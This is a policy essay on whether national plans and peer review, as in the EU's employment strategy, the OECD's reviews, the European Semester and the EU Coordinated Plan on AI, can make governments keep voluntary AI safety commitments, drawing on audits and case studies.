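# National plans and peer review as a way to coordinate governments' AI safety commitments

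## How national plans and peer review work

Governments can coordinate on a shared problem without a treaty by agreeing on broad goals, writing their own national plans to meet them, and regularly reviewing one another's plans and results. European Union members have coordinated employment policy this way since 1997, through what later became the open method of coordination, and climate diplomacy has its own version, called pledge and review. The method is relevant to AI safety because frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) can cause harm far from the country where a company built it, and most of the promises governments have made to one another about AI, including those at AI summits, are voluntary. When nobody can compel a government to keep a promise, it matters whether regular questions from other governments affect what it does.

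### One government's path through the cycle

Ireland went through a full cycle in the first years of the European Employment Strategy, which the EU launched in 1997. Under the strategy's first two guidelines, the common goal was for governments to offer young people a new start, such as training, work practice or a job, after six months of unemployment, and to offer other unemployed people the same after twelve months.

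Ireland's national plan turned this into a procedure. From September 1998, every jobseeker under 25 who had been out of work for six months received a letter inviting them to an interview at FÁS, the national training and employment authority, where an adviser drew up an individual plan. Weishaupt (2009), in *Money, votes or ‘good’ ideas?*, treats this as a sharp break. Before 1998, the employment offices never called in many people on benefits and hardly ever applied sanctions.

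Each year the fifteen member states then reported how they had carried out the last plan and adjusted it to new guidelines, according to the Council of the European Union's *Council Recommendation on the implementation of Member States' employment policies* (2001). Two committees of national officials, one for employment and one for economic policy, reviewed the draft findings country by country. The Council of the European Union's *Draft Joint Employment Report 2000* (2000), which has a chapter on Ireland, is the text after their review. The Council could also address non-binding recommendations to a government. It adopted the first set in February 2000, and according to the European Commission's *Recommendation for a Council Recommendation* (2000), the plans that governments submitted that May gave a clear picture of how they had put the recommendations into practice. The cycle then repeated.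 Over the following years Ireland extended its interviews to all jobseekers aged 18 to 64 and moved them forward to the third month of unemployment.

### What peer review is, and what it is not

The guidelines and recommendations discussed here are soft law, meaning written commitments between governments that are not legally binding. A national plan is a government's own statement of what it will do, and by when, to meet a goal it shares with other governments. The standard reference on peer review is Pagani's *Peer Review*, a study from the legal directorate of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy democracies that has used the technique since it was founded. The study defines peer review as the systematic examination of one state's performance by other states, with the aim of helping that state make better policy, adopt best practices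 and comply with agreed standards.

The OECD's *L'examen par les pairs* (2003), which builds on Pagani's study, distinguishes peer review from three similar practices. Unlike a court, peer review never issues a binding judgment. Unlike a fact-finding mission, it judges performance as well as establishing what happened. It also involves an exchange of questions and answers, which is missing from systems where governments only file reports.

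The OECD's reviews mostly follow the same steps. The country assesses itself and answers a questionnaire. Examiners, who are officials from a few other countries, then join the OECD's permanent staff, the secretariat, in talks with the country's authorities, and sometimes visit. The secretariat drafts a report, and the examiners lead the full committee's debate on it. In the OECD's review of Italy's foreign aid, completed in March 2026, two other donor countries and the secretariat consulted 113 organisations, mainly in Italy and Ethiopia. The committee discussed the draft on 12 March and approved its recommendations on 18 March.

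Two details of this procedure affect how much weight a finding can carry. The secretariat usually does much of the work, so peer review depends heavily on staff who do not represent other governments. Committees generally adopt the final report by consensus, but the OECD also warns that the country under review should not be able to block any part of it. It is unclear how both can hold when the findings are harsh.

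Independent review differs from peer review in that it is done by auditors or experts who do not represent a government. The two are often used together. C2ES's *Post-2012 Climate Policy* (2010), a survey of international regimes ranging from trade to human rights, found that all of them combined some expert technical assessment with some form of political or peer review. This makes sense because experts can check whether a government's figures are right, while other governments are better placed to ask why it fell behind on a commitment.

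Many reviews are also process-only, meaning that governments must at most report and answer questions, with no required policy and no penalty. In the OECD's aid reviews, for example, a country that ignores the recommendations faces no sanctions (OECD, 2011). Borrás and Radaelli (2010), in *Recalibrating the Open Method of Coordination*, argue that governments typically choose a procedure, which fixes who does what and when, rather than a rule because they disagree about the substance of policy and about who should have the power to decide it.

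### Four ways review might change policy

If a government faces no consequences for ignoring its reviewers, it must have some other reason to change course. Practitioners and researchers have proposed roughly four such reasons, and each should leave different evidence.

Insiders' favourite explanation for how peer review changes policy is that governments learn from each other. In *Peer review in the context of regional integration*, Comley (2007), then an Australian Treasury official and a former vice-chair of the OECD's economic review committee, calls this learning the core of peer review and notes that reviewers often learn from the country under review. For instance, many OECD countries had growing numbers of people on sickness and disability benefits, so when Denmark or the Netherlands came up for review, the other delegates wanted to hear about the new approaches those two had tried.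 If learning drives change, a country should adopt a policy that was absent from its domestic debate, in a form recognisably taken from abroad, and its officials should be able to say where they got it. Weishaupt sets a stricter test, under which a party that had opposed the change should adopt it without a financial incentive, and very different countries should end up with similar policies.

Peer review can embarrass governments through publicity, comparison and sometimes rankings. According to the OECD's account, rankings need clear rules that the countries have accepted, because without them a review can turn into a diplomatic quarrel over places in the ranking. If embarrassment works, one would expect laggards to change more than leaders, to change the things the ranking measures, and to do so shortly before the reviewers arrive or soon after they publish. Comley doubts that embarrassment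 often changes policy. In Comley's view, pressing a government to do what it does not want to do "rarely if ever works" unless the policy is in that government's own interest, and adding sanctions would stop the frank exchange of information on which the rest of the review depends. That judgment comes from a committee of economic officials who broadly share a goal, and Comley expressly sets aside cases in which sanctions exist outside the review, so it may not apply to other fields.

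How much a review embarrasses a government also depends on who conducts it. In *Who Reviews Whom, Where and Why?*, Iannantuoni, Dietrich and Reinsberg (2022) cite Terman and Voeten's finding that states went easier on their strategic partners in the United Nations' human rights reviews. But in their own data on 516 OECD aid reviews between 1962 and 2020, a donor's strategic or ideological allies were no more likely than other states to be its examiners. Donors did have some influence over which recipient countries the reviewers visited.

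Members of a government often disagree, and an outside verdict can give domestic reformers an argument to use. A ministry may have wanted a reform for years but lost to a finance department or a lobby, and it can then cite the verdict in support. Weishaupt reports that officials in Ireland's enterprise department had been eager to introduce the jobseeker interviews, and that the EU guideline gave them leverage. Austria's trade union federation similarly cited a 2002 EU target, childcare places for at least a third of children under three by 2010, against a government that was unwilling to pay for them. Evidence of this effect would be a reform whose advocates supported it before the review and then quoted the review in parliament, in the press and in budget talks. The size of the country probably matters. Comley repeats a common view among people with OECD experience that reviews have more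 influence in smaller countries, and adds that in American politics an international organisation's verdict may even backfire.

The slowest of the four is the formation of habits among officials. Somebody has to collect the data for a review, and ministries that rarely speak to each other have to agree on the answers. The Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, a German political foundation, found that after the first round of the UN human rights reviews, the prospect of another round had led many states into internal review and discussion between ministries. It also suspected that many states were going along without much interest. These habits would show up as a data series, a coordinating unit or a yearly meeting that continues between reviews and outlasts a change of government. They may well not lead to any single identifiable reform, which makes them easy to overlook and also easy to claim where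 they don't exist.

### Reporting, policy change and effect

Results come at three levels. The first is reporting, when a government files a document. The second is policy change, when a law, budget or institution changes because of the process. The third is effect, when the risk or problem itself changes. Success at one level is weak evidence of success at the next. Ireland is a good example because economists later measured the effect there.

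Ireland filed its plans and reports, and the letters and interviews were a real change in what the state did. *Activation in Ireland* (McGuinness, O’Connell and colleagues, 2011) examined whether they helped people find work, following some 60,000 people who had registered for unemployment payments in late 2006. Everyone eligible was supposed to be interviewed after thirteen weeks, but the authorities had failed to refer about a quarter of them, for no reason that anyone could find, and these people served as a control group. Referral cut jobseekers' chances of finding work by about 17 per cent. The researchers suggest that jobseekers may have learned from the interview that nobody was going to monitor or sanction them, and so searched less hard. Training courses did help, but training combined with an interview had either no effect or a weakly positive one.

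An earlier study of the same scheme by the ESRI, the Dublin research institute where McGuinness and colleagues also worked, had reached the opposite conclusion. It attributed a significant increase in the number of people leaving unemployment to the interviews and rising demand for labour together. But it did not separate the effect of the interviews from that of the boom, and spells of unemployment had been getting shorter since 1995, three years before the first letter went out. The later study by McGuinness and colleagues deserves more weight because it had a control group, although it covers 2006 to 2008 and cannot show that the scheme failed at the start.

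### Why cause is hard to show

The main difficulty with the middle level, policy change, is showing that the agreement caused it. In a hypothetical case, a parliament votes in March to fund an office to test advanced AI models, which will open the following January. In June the government joins an international agreement that asks every member for a national plan. It submits one in September, with the testing office as the first item. A year later the reviewers visit, find the office open and mark the commitment as fulfilled. The plan and the review are both accurate, but the office would have opened on the same day without the agreement.

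Governments have good reason to fill their plans with things they are going to do anyway, since those are the promises they are surest to keep, and real plans contain many such promises. Borrás and Radaelli report research by Sandra Kröger on the plans that France and Germany wrote for the EU's coordination of social policy. She found that the major reforms in the plans were already under way before the coordination began, and that only a small minority of the relevant people in either country knew the plans existed.

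There is also no way to see what would have happened without the review. The Irish interviews happened to have a control group, but the employment strategy never had one, because all fifteen member states took part. Borrás and Radaelli mention that the OECD, the International Monetary Fund and the Nordic Council were giving advice at the same time, so a reform that matches a recommendation may have had another source.

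Researchers therefore fall back on asking the people involved, which Weishaupt admits is a weak method because politicians like to claim a reform as their own and play down outside influence, while officials whose jobs depend on the process have reason to exaggerate it. In the Irish case, the claim that the interviews were a response to the EU guideline rests on a published account co-written by the director of Ireland's economic and social council, and people in the enterprise department, FÁS, the trade unions and a university supported it. That is decent evidence, and the timing fits. The more specific claim, that civil servants used the guideline as leverage, comes from the European Union's own desk officer for Ireland, in an interview in Brussels nearly nine years after the event. It may well be true, but the desk officer is the kind of official who Weishaupt warns has reason to exaggerate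 the EU's influence.

How much effect one finds also depends on what counts as an effect. Weishaupt calls the strategy effective if it was a critical factor in triggering, amplifying or accelerating a change. On the evidence above, Ireland meets the strictest of these criteria. Austria's spending on programmes for the unemployed rose from about €250 million in the early 1990s to €641 million in 2000. The people Weishaupt interviewed there agreed that the strategy had not started the shift, and most thought it had sped it up. But in the mid to late 1990s almost a third of Austria's budget for such programmes came from an EU fund, and it is hard to say how much of the acceleration was due to review and how much to the money. Researchers can narrow the range of answers with dated documents, such as a budget vote from before the guideline, a draft law that had been shelved for years, or a memo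 in which an official cites the reviewers to win an argument.

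## The European Union's employment strategy and economic reviews

Many researchers have looked for evidence of that kind in the EU's employment strategy, partly because EU leaders later copied it in many other fields.

In the 1990s, EU governments wanted to coordinate their employment policies, but their welfare systems were too different, and the EU's powers too limited, for common legislation, as Kröger explains in *The Open Method of Coordination* (2009). In 1997 a group of mostly social-democratic governments instead added an employment chapter to the Treaty of Amsterdam, and the employment strategy followed later that year. The precedent was the broad economic guidelines that EU members had been agreeing on since the Maastricht Treaty of 1992, which were also non-binding and were meant to keep national policies consistent with monetary union.

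EU leaders named the open method of coordination in March 2000, at a summit in Lisbon where they promised to make the EU the world's most competitive knowledge economy within a decade. They also wanted to raise the employment rate from 61 per cent to as close as possible to 70. Rodrigues (2001), who had coordinated the summit as an adviser to Portugal's prime minister, António Guterres, presents the method in *The Open Method of Coordination as a New Governance Tool* as a way to carry out this long-term strategy. In the European Council's *Presidency Conclusions* (2000), the leaders described four elements: EU guidelines with timetables; indicators and benchmarks for comparing countries; national targets and measures that follow from the guidelines; and periodic monitoring, evaluation and peer review. The leaders wrote in the same document that no new process was needed, although Guterres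 called the method "a true revolution in our working methods", according to the news agency Agence Europe.

EU governments copied the employment strategy in other policy areas before anyone could know whether it worked. In the conclusions of the March 2000 Lisbon summit, they credited it with a substantial fall in unemployment, but the strategy was little more than two years old, and in the same document they described the best economic outlook for a generation. They had no way to separate the strategy's effect from that of the economy. They nevertheless extended the method to social exclusion in 2000, pensions in 2001, and health and long-term care in 2004, and a later plan for AI follows a similar pattern.

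### The yearly cycle

Austria is a useful country in which to follow the cycle, because its first plan had numbers in it.

Each year the Council adopted guidelines proposed by the Commission. In one of them, it asked governments to raise the share of unemployed people in training and similar programmes to at least 20 per cent. Austria made that figure a target for 2002 in its 1998 national action plan (the strategy's term for a national plan). The government also undertook to halve the flow of people into long-term unemployment, among both under-25s and adults. According to Weishaupt, the ministry and the employment service referred to these targets in all their official reports from then on.

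Austria's plan then went through the same committee review, joint report and possible recommendations as Ireland's.

Later events in Austria had little to do with any of this. In 2000 a new coalition of the centre-right and the populist right, which had campaigned on a zero deficit, froze the budget for these programmes, and Austria narrowly missed its targets. Record youth unemployment then became a central issue in the election of autumn 2002. Every party promised to act, and after winning again the coalition raised the budget by about €100 million, or 15 per cent. It called the EU's employment targets a top priority both in its new programme and in its programme of 2000, the year of the freeze, so a government's professed commitment to the targets is a poor guide to what it will spend.

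By 2004 many people were dissatisfied with how governments were carrying out the Lisbon goals. A reform in 2005 merged the employment guidelines with the economic ones, replaced the one-year cycle with a three-year one and shifted much of the work into bilateral talks between the Commission and each government. Borrás and Radaelli note that this left less room for peer review. The later evidence is therefore less useful for judging how governments can influence one another than for judging how the Commission can influence them.

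### Learning or cheap talk

Researchers have long disagreed about whether the open method changes anything. Optimists think governments learn from each other through it, while pessimists think governments only talk and do nothing more.

In June 2010, Borrás and Radaelli reviewed the 52 articles on the method that had appeared in journals covered by the Social Sciences Citation Index and that other researchers had cited at least once. Of these, 19 were on the employment strategy and 15 on social policy. In 25 articles, researchers found that information or learning had spread. In 14 they found cheap talk, in eight that national policies had converged, and in six that the method had complemented binding law. The other 15 articles reported none of these effects. The figures add up to more than 52 because some articles reported more than one effect.

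The 25 to 14 split in the method's favour is weak evidence that it works. Of the 52 articles, 29 contained no original data. In 43, the researchers described or narrated events, and only one relied on quantitative methods alone. Only 11 were studies of particular countries; the rest covered the whole EU and used countries as illustrations. The largest group of articles, 13, started from theories about learning, socialisation and ideas, and researchers who look for learning are probably more likely to report it. Borrás and Radaelli warn that the sample may not represent the whole of what researchers know.

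Learning also doesn't necessarily change policy. An official may come home from Brussels with a better understanding of Danish training schemes without any law or budget changing. In an earlier review of the research, Radaelli found some evidence of learning at EU level, limited evidence that governments had adopted the EU's economic ideas, and almost none that good ideas had travelled upwards from national and local experiments. The method's more ambitious supporters had hoped for this last kind of learning, since they saw the EU as a laboratory in which governments try different policies and pass on whatever works.

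Kröger's survey of the critical literature lists many practical reasons why so little learning takes place. Officials face too many documents and have too little time to discuss them, often in a language they speak badly. Governments send reports on what they already do instead of plans. Senior politicians stay away, and what the participants do learn often fails to reach senior officials in their own ministries. Miriam Hartlapp, whose work Borrás and Radaelli summarise, makes a more basic objection. People learn when they can admit to problems and argue openly, but governments often bargain over guidelines, indicators and reports. This makes it hard for a minister to learn from a failure while negotiating how a joint report will present it.

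The sceptics' best evidence from individual countries is still Kröger's finding that the major reforms in the French and German social plans predated the process, although this rules out an effect only on those reforms. She did find one side effect, which was more attention in both countries to homelessness, over-indebtedness and the situation of ethnic minorities. In a book on the same two countries, Kröger (2008) blames the lack of a common anti-poverty policy on governments' resistance and their different ideas of social justice, neither of which more meetings would be likely to remove.

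### Belgian pensions

Belgium is the most detailed case on the other side. For *Against the odds*, Vanhercke (2009) interviewed more than 30 decision-makers in Belgium and at EU level about the open method's role in pension policy, and several described using it as a tool.

In December 2006 Belgium raised the minimum income it guarantees to older people. A former pensions minister told Vanhercke that the government had justified the increase by pointing out that the benefit was below the EU's poverty line. He or she added that probably nobody would now dare to reverse the increase. The following summer, supporters of a bill to raise the minimum pension of the self-employed used the same argument in the Belgian Senate.

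It is hard to describe the case of early retirement as embarrassment, because the Belgian government wanted the criticism. In 2003, according to a former head of the pensions minister's office, the minister told staff to keep some of the Commission's wording about abandoning early retirement because it would soon be useful. The minister felt that too few people were warning about the future of social security. Belgium later tightened the age conditions for early retirement in a package called the Generation Pact, which also introduced a bonus for people who keep working after 62. Negotiators from both the unions and the employers said that European statistics and arguments had played a key role. One trade union official complained of a "terror of benchmarks" but said in the same interview that the unions had learned to use them when it suited them.

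Vanhercke concludes that the method works as a "selective amplifier", strengthening some domestic demands mostly because people within the country use it, and less because of peer pressure. As with Ireland's jobseeker interviews, the evidence points much more to reformers using the EU as leverage than to governments acting out of embarrassment.

Belgium is a poor basis for generalising, because Vanhercke chose it as a country where an effect was most likely. It is small, friendly to the EU and used to gradual, informal reform, and its ministers had helped to design the pensions process in 2001. Most of the evidence is people's recollections, and Belgium was already under pressure over the cost of its pensions from the OECD and the EU's economic guidelines. A British official on the committee that ran the same process called it a bureaucratic exercise "of no particular value to the UK". The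 method also brought no new people into the debate and helped only those already taking part. In a later article, *Has open coordination mattered?*, Vanhercke again finds Belgians using the method's tools for their own purposes, but less so in pensions than in social exclusion.

Kröger's "pessimist" results and Vanhercke's "optimist" ones can be reconciled. In France and Germany, hardly anyone with influence knew about the plans, so few could use them. In Belgium, ministers, unions and employers knew the European figures well and were already fighting over what to do about pensions. A review seems to affect policy only when there is an ongoing domestic dispute and someone involved in it has read the review. Borrás and Radaelli cite related work by Mikkel Mailand, who hypothesizes that the method matters less where political parties already agree, because nobody then needs the extra argument.

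### Whether to judge the method as if it were law

Some critics think the method's design makes failure likely, whatever the country studies may show. Martin Lodge, who examined the method in pensions and information technology policy, argues that any system of control needs clear standards, accurate information and participants who are willing to change their behaviour, and that the open method has none of these. Timo Idema and Daniel Kelemen argue that for the method to work, the Commission would have to be able to detect when a government was breaking its commitments and react in a way that made the threat of shaming credible, and governments would have to leave the Commission's authority intact. They find that the method meets none of these conditions. They also call it a red herring that distracts from a more important trend towards formal EU policy-making.

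Borrás and Radaelli argue that critics who say the method "has no teeth" are wrongly judging it by the standards of EU law, which it was never meant to be. It would often make no sense to impose penalties, such as fining a country for failing to spend 3 per cent of its GDP on research, when private companies pay for much of that research. In social policy, the EU lacks the power to impose penalties anyway. Governments have also vigorously rejected naming and shaming as a general approach, and when the Commission tried to make research funding conditional on a charter for researchers, they forced it to soften the terms.

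This reply works better against Idema and Kelemen than against Lodge. A test of whether the Commission can catch and shame offenders does assume that the point is enforcement. But a government needs clear standards and accurate, comparable figures to learn from its neighbours just as much as to police them, and Lodge found very little comparable information in the pensions process. If governments refuse both penalties and shaming, that explains why the method is weak but doesn't make it any stronger.

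It is probably more useful to compare the open method with what governments would have done without it. For employment and pensions in 2000, each government would have acted alone, with the OECD's advice available, because the members would not have passed an EU law. A small effect is still worth having by that comparison, provided that the method takes few resources and doesn't become an excuse for avoiding a binding rule that governments could agree on. Idema and Kelemen's charge of distraction concerns that last condition, and the 52 articles do not settle whether the method meets it.

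### The European Semester

After the financial crisis, the EU put its employment guidelines, economic guidelines and budget rules on a single calendar, called the European Semester. This made the process much easier for researchers to study than earlier ones, because every government now received numbered recommendations each year and the Commission graded how far they were carried out.

The cycle starts in November, when the Commission publishes its priorities for the coming year. In February it issues a report on each country. Governments submit their budget plans and national reform programmes in April, the Commission proposes recommendations in May, and the Council, made up of national ministers, approves them in July. The Council can amend the text, but it is expected to follow the Commission or explain publicly why it disagrees. The next February's country reports cover each government's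 progress. The Commission does most of the reviewing, so the Semester is only partly peer review as the OECD practises it. The EU can penalise governments over budget deficits and serious economic imbalances, but the other recommendations carry no penalty.

The EU's external auditor, the European Court of Auditors, examined the results in *The European Semester* (2020). Between 2011 and 2017, governments fully carried out 1.6 per cent of the recommendations within a year of receiving them and made substantial progress on another 4.6 per cent. A year is a short time to reform a pension system, and the Commission later began to grade recommendations over several years as well. On that measure, for 2011 to 2018, governments had fully carried out 9 per cent, made substantial progress on 17 per cent, made "some progress" on about 44 per cent, and made limited or no progress on the remaining 30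 per cent.

Whether this is a failure depends largely on the middle category, "some progress". The Commission may use this grade when a parliament has passed a law but nobody has yet taken the decisions needed to carry it out. A new law is a policy change, so the 26 per cent figure probably understates how often national policy moved in the recommended direction. But the grades do not distinguish reforms that governments had planned anyway.

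According to *Countries are still slow to follow European Union policy recommendations*, by the Brussels think tank Bruegel, the rate of implementation was modest from the start in 2011 and gradually fell until the pandemic.

The auditors partly blamed the recommendations themselves. A single 2016 recommendation to Italy covered public administration, corruption and the length of civil trials. Individual recommendations had no deadlines, although the Commission expected governments to act within 12 to 18 months, and many recurred year after year. In 2015 the Commission recommended a tax reform to Belgium on the assumption that it was funded, but later talks revealed a financing gap of about 1.5 per cent of Belgium's GDP. The Commission also gave governments no formal written feedback on gaps in their national reform programmes, such as missing EU priorities. It could issue a warning or recommend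 specific measures when a government did not respond, but in the auditors' sample it had not recommended any such measures, even where it had repeated the same advice for years.

These are faults in how the Commission ran the process, and it could fix most of them without new powers. Because the EU had not tried a well-run version, it is harder to conclude that soft recommendations cannot work.

The target of spending 3 per cent of GDP on research dates from the Lisbon strategy, and EU leaders renewed it in 2010. Spending rose by 0.16 percentage points between 2000 and 2010, to 1.93 per cent, and reached 2.12 per cent in 2018, still well below the target. Yet in 2017 the Commission made no recommendation on research to 17 countries that were not approaching their own national targets. The auditors expected the EU to meet six of its eight main targets for 2020, however, including those on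 employment and education, though economic recovery after the crisis may account for much of that.

### Tying money to reforms

In February 2021 the EU created the Recovery and Resilience Facility, a fund of €650 billion in grants and loans to help countries recover from the pandemic. To get the money, each government had to write a plan of reforms and investments that addressed all, or a "significant subset", of the recommendations it had received under the Semester. Each plan set milestones and targets with dates, which the Council wrote into a formal decision. The Commission pays out as the government meets them, so a recommendation that a government had been free to ignore could become a condition for receiving billions of euros.

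Governments had considerable freedom in choosing what to promise. Neither the law nor the Commission defined a "significant subset". Agence Europe's *European Court of Auditors satisfaction with European Commission’s assessment* reports that Germany's plan had 129 milestones and targets and Italy's had 527. Agence Europe's *Labour markets European Court of Auditors gives mixed assessment of effectiveness*, an account of an audit from March 2025, reports that the planned labour reforms fully or largely addressed 40 per cent of the individual points in the recommendations and marginally addressed another 26 per cent, which leaves about a third untouched.

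For *RRF support for an improved business environment* (2025), the European Court of Auditors tracked 82 points about business conditions from the 2019 and 2020 recommendations. By the end of 2024, governments had fully or substantially carried out 29 of them, or 35 per cent. But they had carried out about a quarter of the 82 without any RRF money, which leaves only eight or nine where the money could have made the difference. The only country that had fully carried out all its points did so without RRF money.

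The auditors also looked closely at 25 reforms in Bulgaria, Spain, Cyprus and Austria. Governments finished 36 per cent of them more than six months late and had still not finished 28 per cent by April 2025. The finished reforms generally met their milestones, which mostly required a law to enter into force. The auditors judged that 29 per cent of the finished reforms had produced significant results and 47 per cent limited ones. For the rest, governments could show no evidence of results, in some cases because it was too early and in others because nobody was collecting the data. The funding seems to have been fairly effective at getting laws passed, at least eventually, but there is much less evidence that the laws changed anything for companies.

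The 35 per cent and the 26 per cent from before the pandemic are not directly comparable, so they do not show that money raised the rate by nine percentage points. The earlier figure covers whole recommendations in every field, while the later one covers parts of recommendations in a single field, and a part is easier to finish than the whole. Of the 82 points, 62 date from 2020, and most of those asked governments to cushion companies against the pandemic, for instance by keeping credit flowing, which governments had strong reasons to do anyway. Money was also available in the earlier period. A study for the Commission found that countries had allocated about €240 billion from the EU's regional and social funds to problems connected with the recommendations of 2012 to 2015, although the links were broad.

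A comparison within the second period avoids some of these problems, but governments chose which reforms to put in their plans. If they left out reforms they had nearly finished, the reforms without money would look better than they should. The sample provides slightly better evidence, because the auditors could see what the Commission had said about each case. In the four countries, the Commission raised its grade on nine of 15 points, and for six of them it stated that measures under the facility had contributed. This is some evidence that conditional money speeds up reform, though it covers 15 cases and comes from the Commission, which runs the facility.

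The European Commission takes a more favourable view in its 2026 spring package for the Semester, crediting the facility with boosting both reform and investment. Final figures are not yet available because governments had until the end of August 2026 to complete their measures and had left a significant number to the end. The Commission has proposed new national plans for the EU's budget from 2028 to 2034. Analysts at the European Parliament (2026) warn that these plans may repeat some of the facility's weaknesses, citing concerns about transparency, the Parliament's role in scrutiny and the involvement of groups outside government.

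## The European Union's Coordinated Plan on AI

EU governments applied the open method to AI in 2018 for much the same reason they had applied it to employment. National governments are mainly responsible for AI research and its use in the economy, and the EU can do little more than coordinate or support them in industrial policy, research and digital skills. In April, all the member states and Norway signed a declaration promising to cooperate on AI. From June to November, national officials and the European Commission discussed how to do this, and the Commission published its *Coordinated Plan on Artificial Intelligence* (2018) in December.

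### What the plan contained

The plan had 60 measures, 43 for the Commission and 17 for national governments. The main request to governments was to have a national AI strategy by mid-2019, or add AI to an existing one, and to state in it how much they would invest and what they would do. The Commission only "encouraged" this, and it let each government decide the form and contents of its strategy.

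An existing group of national officials working on the digitisation of industry would steer the work and meet at least twice a year. During 2019, governments and the Commission would agree on comparable measures of AI investment and uptake (how widely companies and public bodies use AI). They would then monitor progress and review the plan every year to keep it up to date with the technology.

These promises cover most of what EU leaders had listed at Lisbon in 2000, but peer review is largely missing. Governments agreed to share their strategies and exchange good practice. Nobody set up a procedure for officials from one country to question another country about its strategy, as they had done with employment plans.

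The plan coordinated investment and uptake much more than safety. Its stated ambition was for Europe to lead the world in "cutting-edge, ethical and secure AI", and in April 2019 an expert group appointed by the Commission published ethics guidelines. But the guidelines were not binding, and no institution made sure governments applied them in the same way. Even the plan's testing facilities mainly let companies try out products for farming, health care, manufacturing and cities before selling them.

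The European Commission's *Coordinated Plan on Artificial Intelligence 2021 Review* (2021) aimed to speed up investment, carry out the national strategies and align them. It grouped its measures under four objectives: good conditions for developing AI, a quicker route from research to market, AI that works for people, and leadership in seven sectors, including health and transport. The third objective covered regulation, which the EU pursued through a binding law, the AI Act.

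The case is therefore only indirect evidence about AI safety. It should also have been a fairly easy test of the method, because most governments want more AI investment at home anyway. They may be less keen to accept limits on their own companies.

### The 2024 audit

The European Court of Auditors' *EU Artificial intelligence ambition* (2024) is the first audit of how well the Commission had helped to develop AI in the EU. The auditors read the Commission's documents and data and interviewed its officials. They also surveyed the 27 national authorities that coordinate AI policy, of which 20 replied, and interviewed the authorities of Belgium, Finland and Spain. Because they were judging the Commission, they reported more on what it left undone than on why governments acted as they did. The seven authorities that didn't reply may have cared least about the plan, in which case the survey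 overstates how engaged governments were.

Ten of the 28 countries then in the EU had published strategies by the June 2019 deadline. Five of them (France, Finland, Sweden, Germany and the United Kingdom) had done so before the plan existed. The other five were Czechia, Denmark, Lithuania, Luxembourg and Portugal. In December 2018 the European Commission had already listed Czechia, Denmark and Portugal among the countries writing a strategy, so the deadline can at most have sped up their work, though they may have started because they knew a plan was coming.

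By mid-2023 the auditors still counted four countries without a strategy: Bulgaria, Croatia, Greece and Romania. The count depends on what qualifies as a strategy. The OECD's *Progress in Implementing the European Union Coordinated Plan on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which draws on surveys and interviews of governments in 2024, counts a "concept" that Bulgaria published in 2020 as a strategy, but lists Slovakia as still preparing one.

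Some countries had a strategy but no multi-year targets for public spending on AI. The 2018 plan had called for strategies that set out investment levels, but only nine of the 20 authorities that answered the European Court of Auditors had such targets.

Neither the Commission nor the expert group held the promised annual reviews. The Commission wrote one internal report, in 2022, on the 2021 version of the plan. It covered only some of the Commission's own actions and none of the recommendations to governments. It was still useful because it showed that 20 of the 38 actions due by the end of 2022 were late.

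The Commission's research service, the Joint Research Centre, compared national strategies in three reports between 2020 and 2022. The Commission learned, among other things, that governments' priority sectors only partly matched the seven in the EU plan. Neither the Commission nor the expert group made recommendations in response. The Commission then ended the monitoring, and no comparison appeared in 2023, when the success of ChatGPT was leading many governments to rethink their strategies.

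The group of national officials was the only body coordinating the plan, and it was weak. It had no full mandate from senior politicians and no terms of reference, and the Council did not follow up its work. The Commission consulted it mainly while preparing the plans and its own next steps. The auditors compare the group unfavourably with a permanent US committee that coordinates federal agencies' AI research. That comparison is rather unfair, since those agencies all belong to one government.

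### How the EU met its target and fell further behind

The plan's main numerical goal was for public and private investment in AI in the EU to total €20 billion over 2018–2020, and to rise to €20 billion a year during the following decade. Investment exceeded the first target, but the gap in AI investment between the EU and the United States more than doubled between 2018 and 2020.

The EU could exceed its investment target while the gap with other economies grew, because the target was a fixed sum that didn't depend on what others spent. For example, if one economy raises its yearly investment from €5 billion to €10 billion while another goes from €10 billion to €21 billion, the first beats any target below €10 billion, but the gap between them grows from €5 billion to €11 billion.

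The target was also low by international standards. Spread over three years, €20 billion is about €6.7 billion a year. An outside study that the auditors cite put investment in 2016 at €2.4–3.2 billion in Europe and €12.1–18.6 billion in North America. The EU's target was at least double Europe's 2016 level but, if the figures are comparable, only between a third and a little over half of what North America had invested two years before the plan. The Commission did not raise the target in 2021, when it had newer figures.

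Beating the target is weak evidence that the plan worked, because much of the money was private, governments had not agreed how much each would contribute, and the Commission had not specified how to measure the total. The OECD and the Commission did not publish a common method until September 2025. In *What gets measured gets managed*, the OECD reports that by this method AI investment in the EU came to about €257 billion in 2023 (range €220–294 billion), almost thirteen times the yearly target for 2030.

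The new definition is very broad. Skills make up 41 per cent of the total, data and equipment 37 per cent, and research and development only 13 per cent. Private investors account for 73 per cent of the total. Under that definition, the €20 billion target gives no government a reason to do anything differently.

The EU had trouble measuring even its own AI spending. The European Court of Auditors found €1.4 billion of AI research and innovation grants in 2021 and 2022, €0.6 billion below target. The European Commission put EU funding for the same two years at more than €3 billion. The auditors counted signed grants with terms such as "machine learning" in the project title, which probably misses some projects. The Commission based its figure on its calls for proposals and on more detailed tagging of AI across Horizon Europe, its main research programme.

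### The Commission's reply and what followed

The Commission replied that the 2018 plan had evidently succeeded, because 23 governments had made AI an early priority and adopted strategies, even if some were late. It still accepted the auditors' recommendations to reassess the investment target and monitor the plan regularly. It also agreed to give small companies a single point of access to EU-funded AI facilities and to do more to get research results used.

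The Commission rejected national investment targets. It argued that they could lead countries to duplicate one another's work in popular areas such as generative AI and neglect less popular ones, whereas pooled money could pay for things like supercomputers that few countries could afford alone. It also refused to tag AI spending across the EU budget or set AI-specific performance indicators, mostly because of the extra reporting, and saw no need to study a new financing scheme for small AI companies.

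The argument for pooling is strong for supercomputers, but it doesn't rule out national targets. A government could count its share of a joint machine towards its own target, and if the target covered only total spending, it could still choose which areas to fund. Without national targets, it is hard to show that a particular government is behind. Austria's unions could use the EU's childcare target against their government because they could compare it with the number of childcare places in Austria. An Austrian AI researcher who wanted more public money would have found no comparable target in the Coordinated Plan.

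The Commission had promised to base a new investment target on the OECD's figures. But the EU announced a goal of €200 billion at the Paris AI summit in February 2025, seven months before those figures came out, and has since announced another €100 billion. *From frameworks to factories* (2026), by the think tank Open Future, asks whether anyone can verify such claims.

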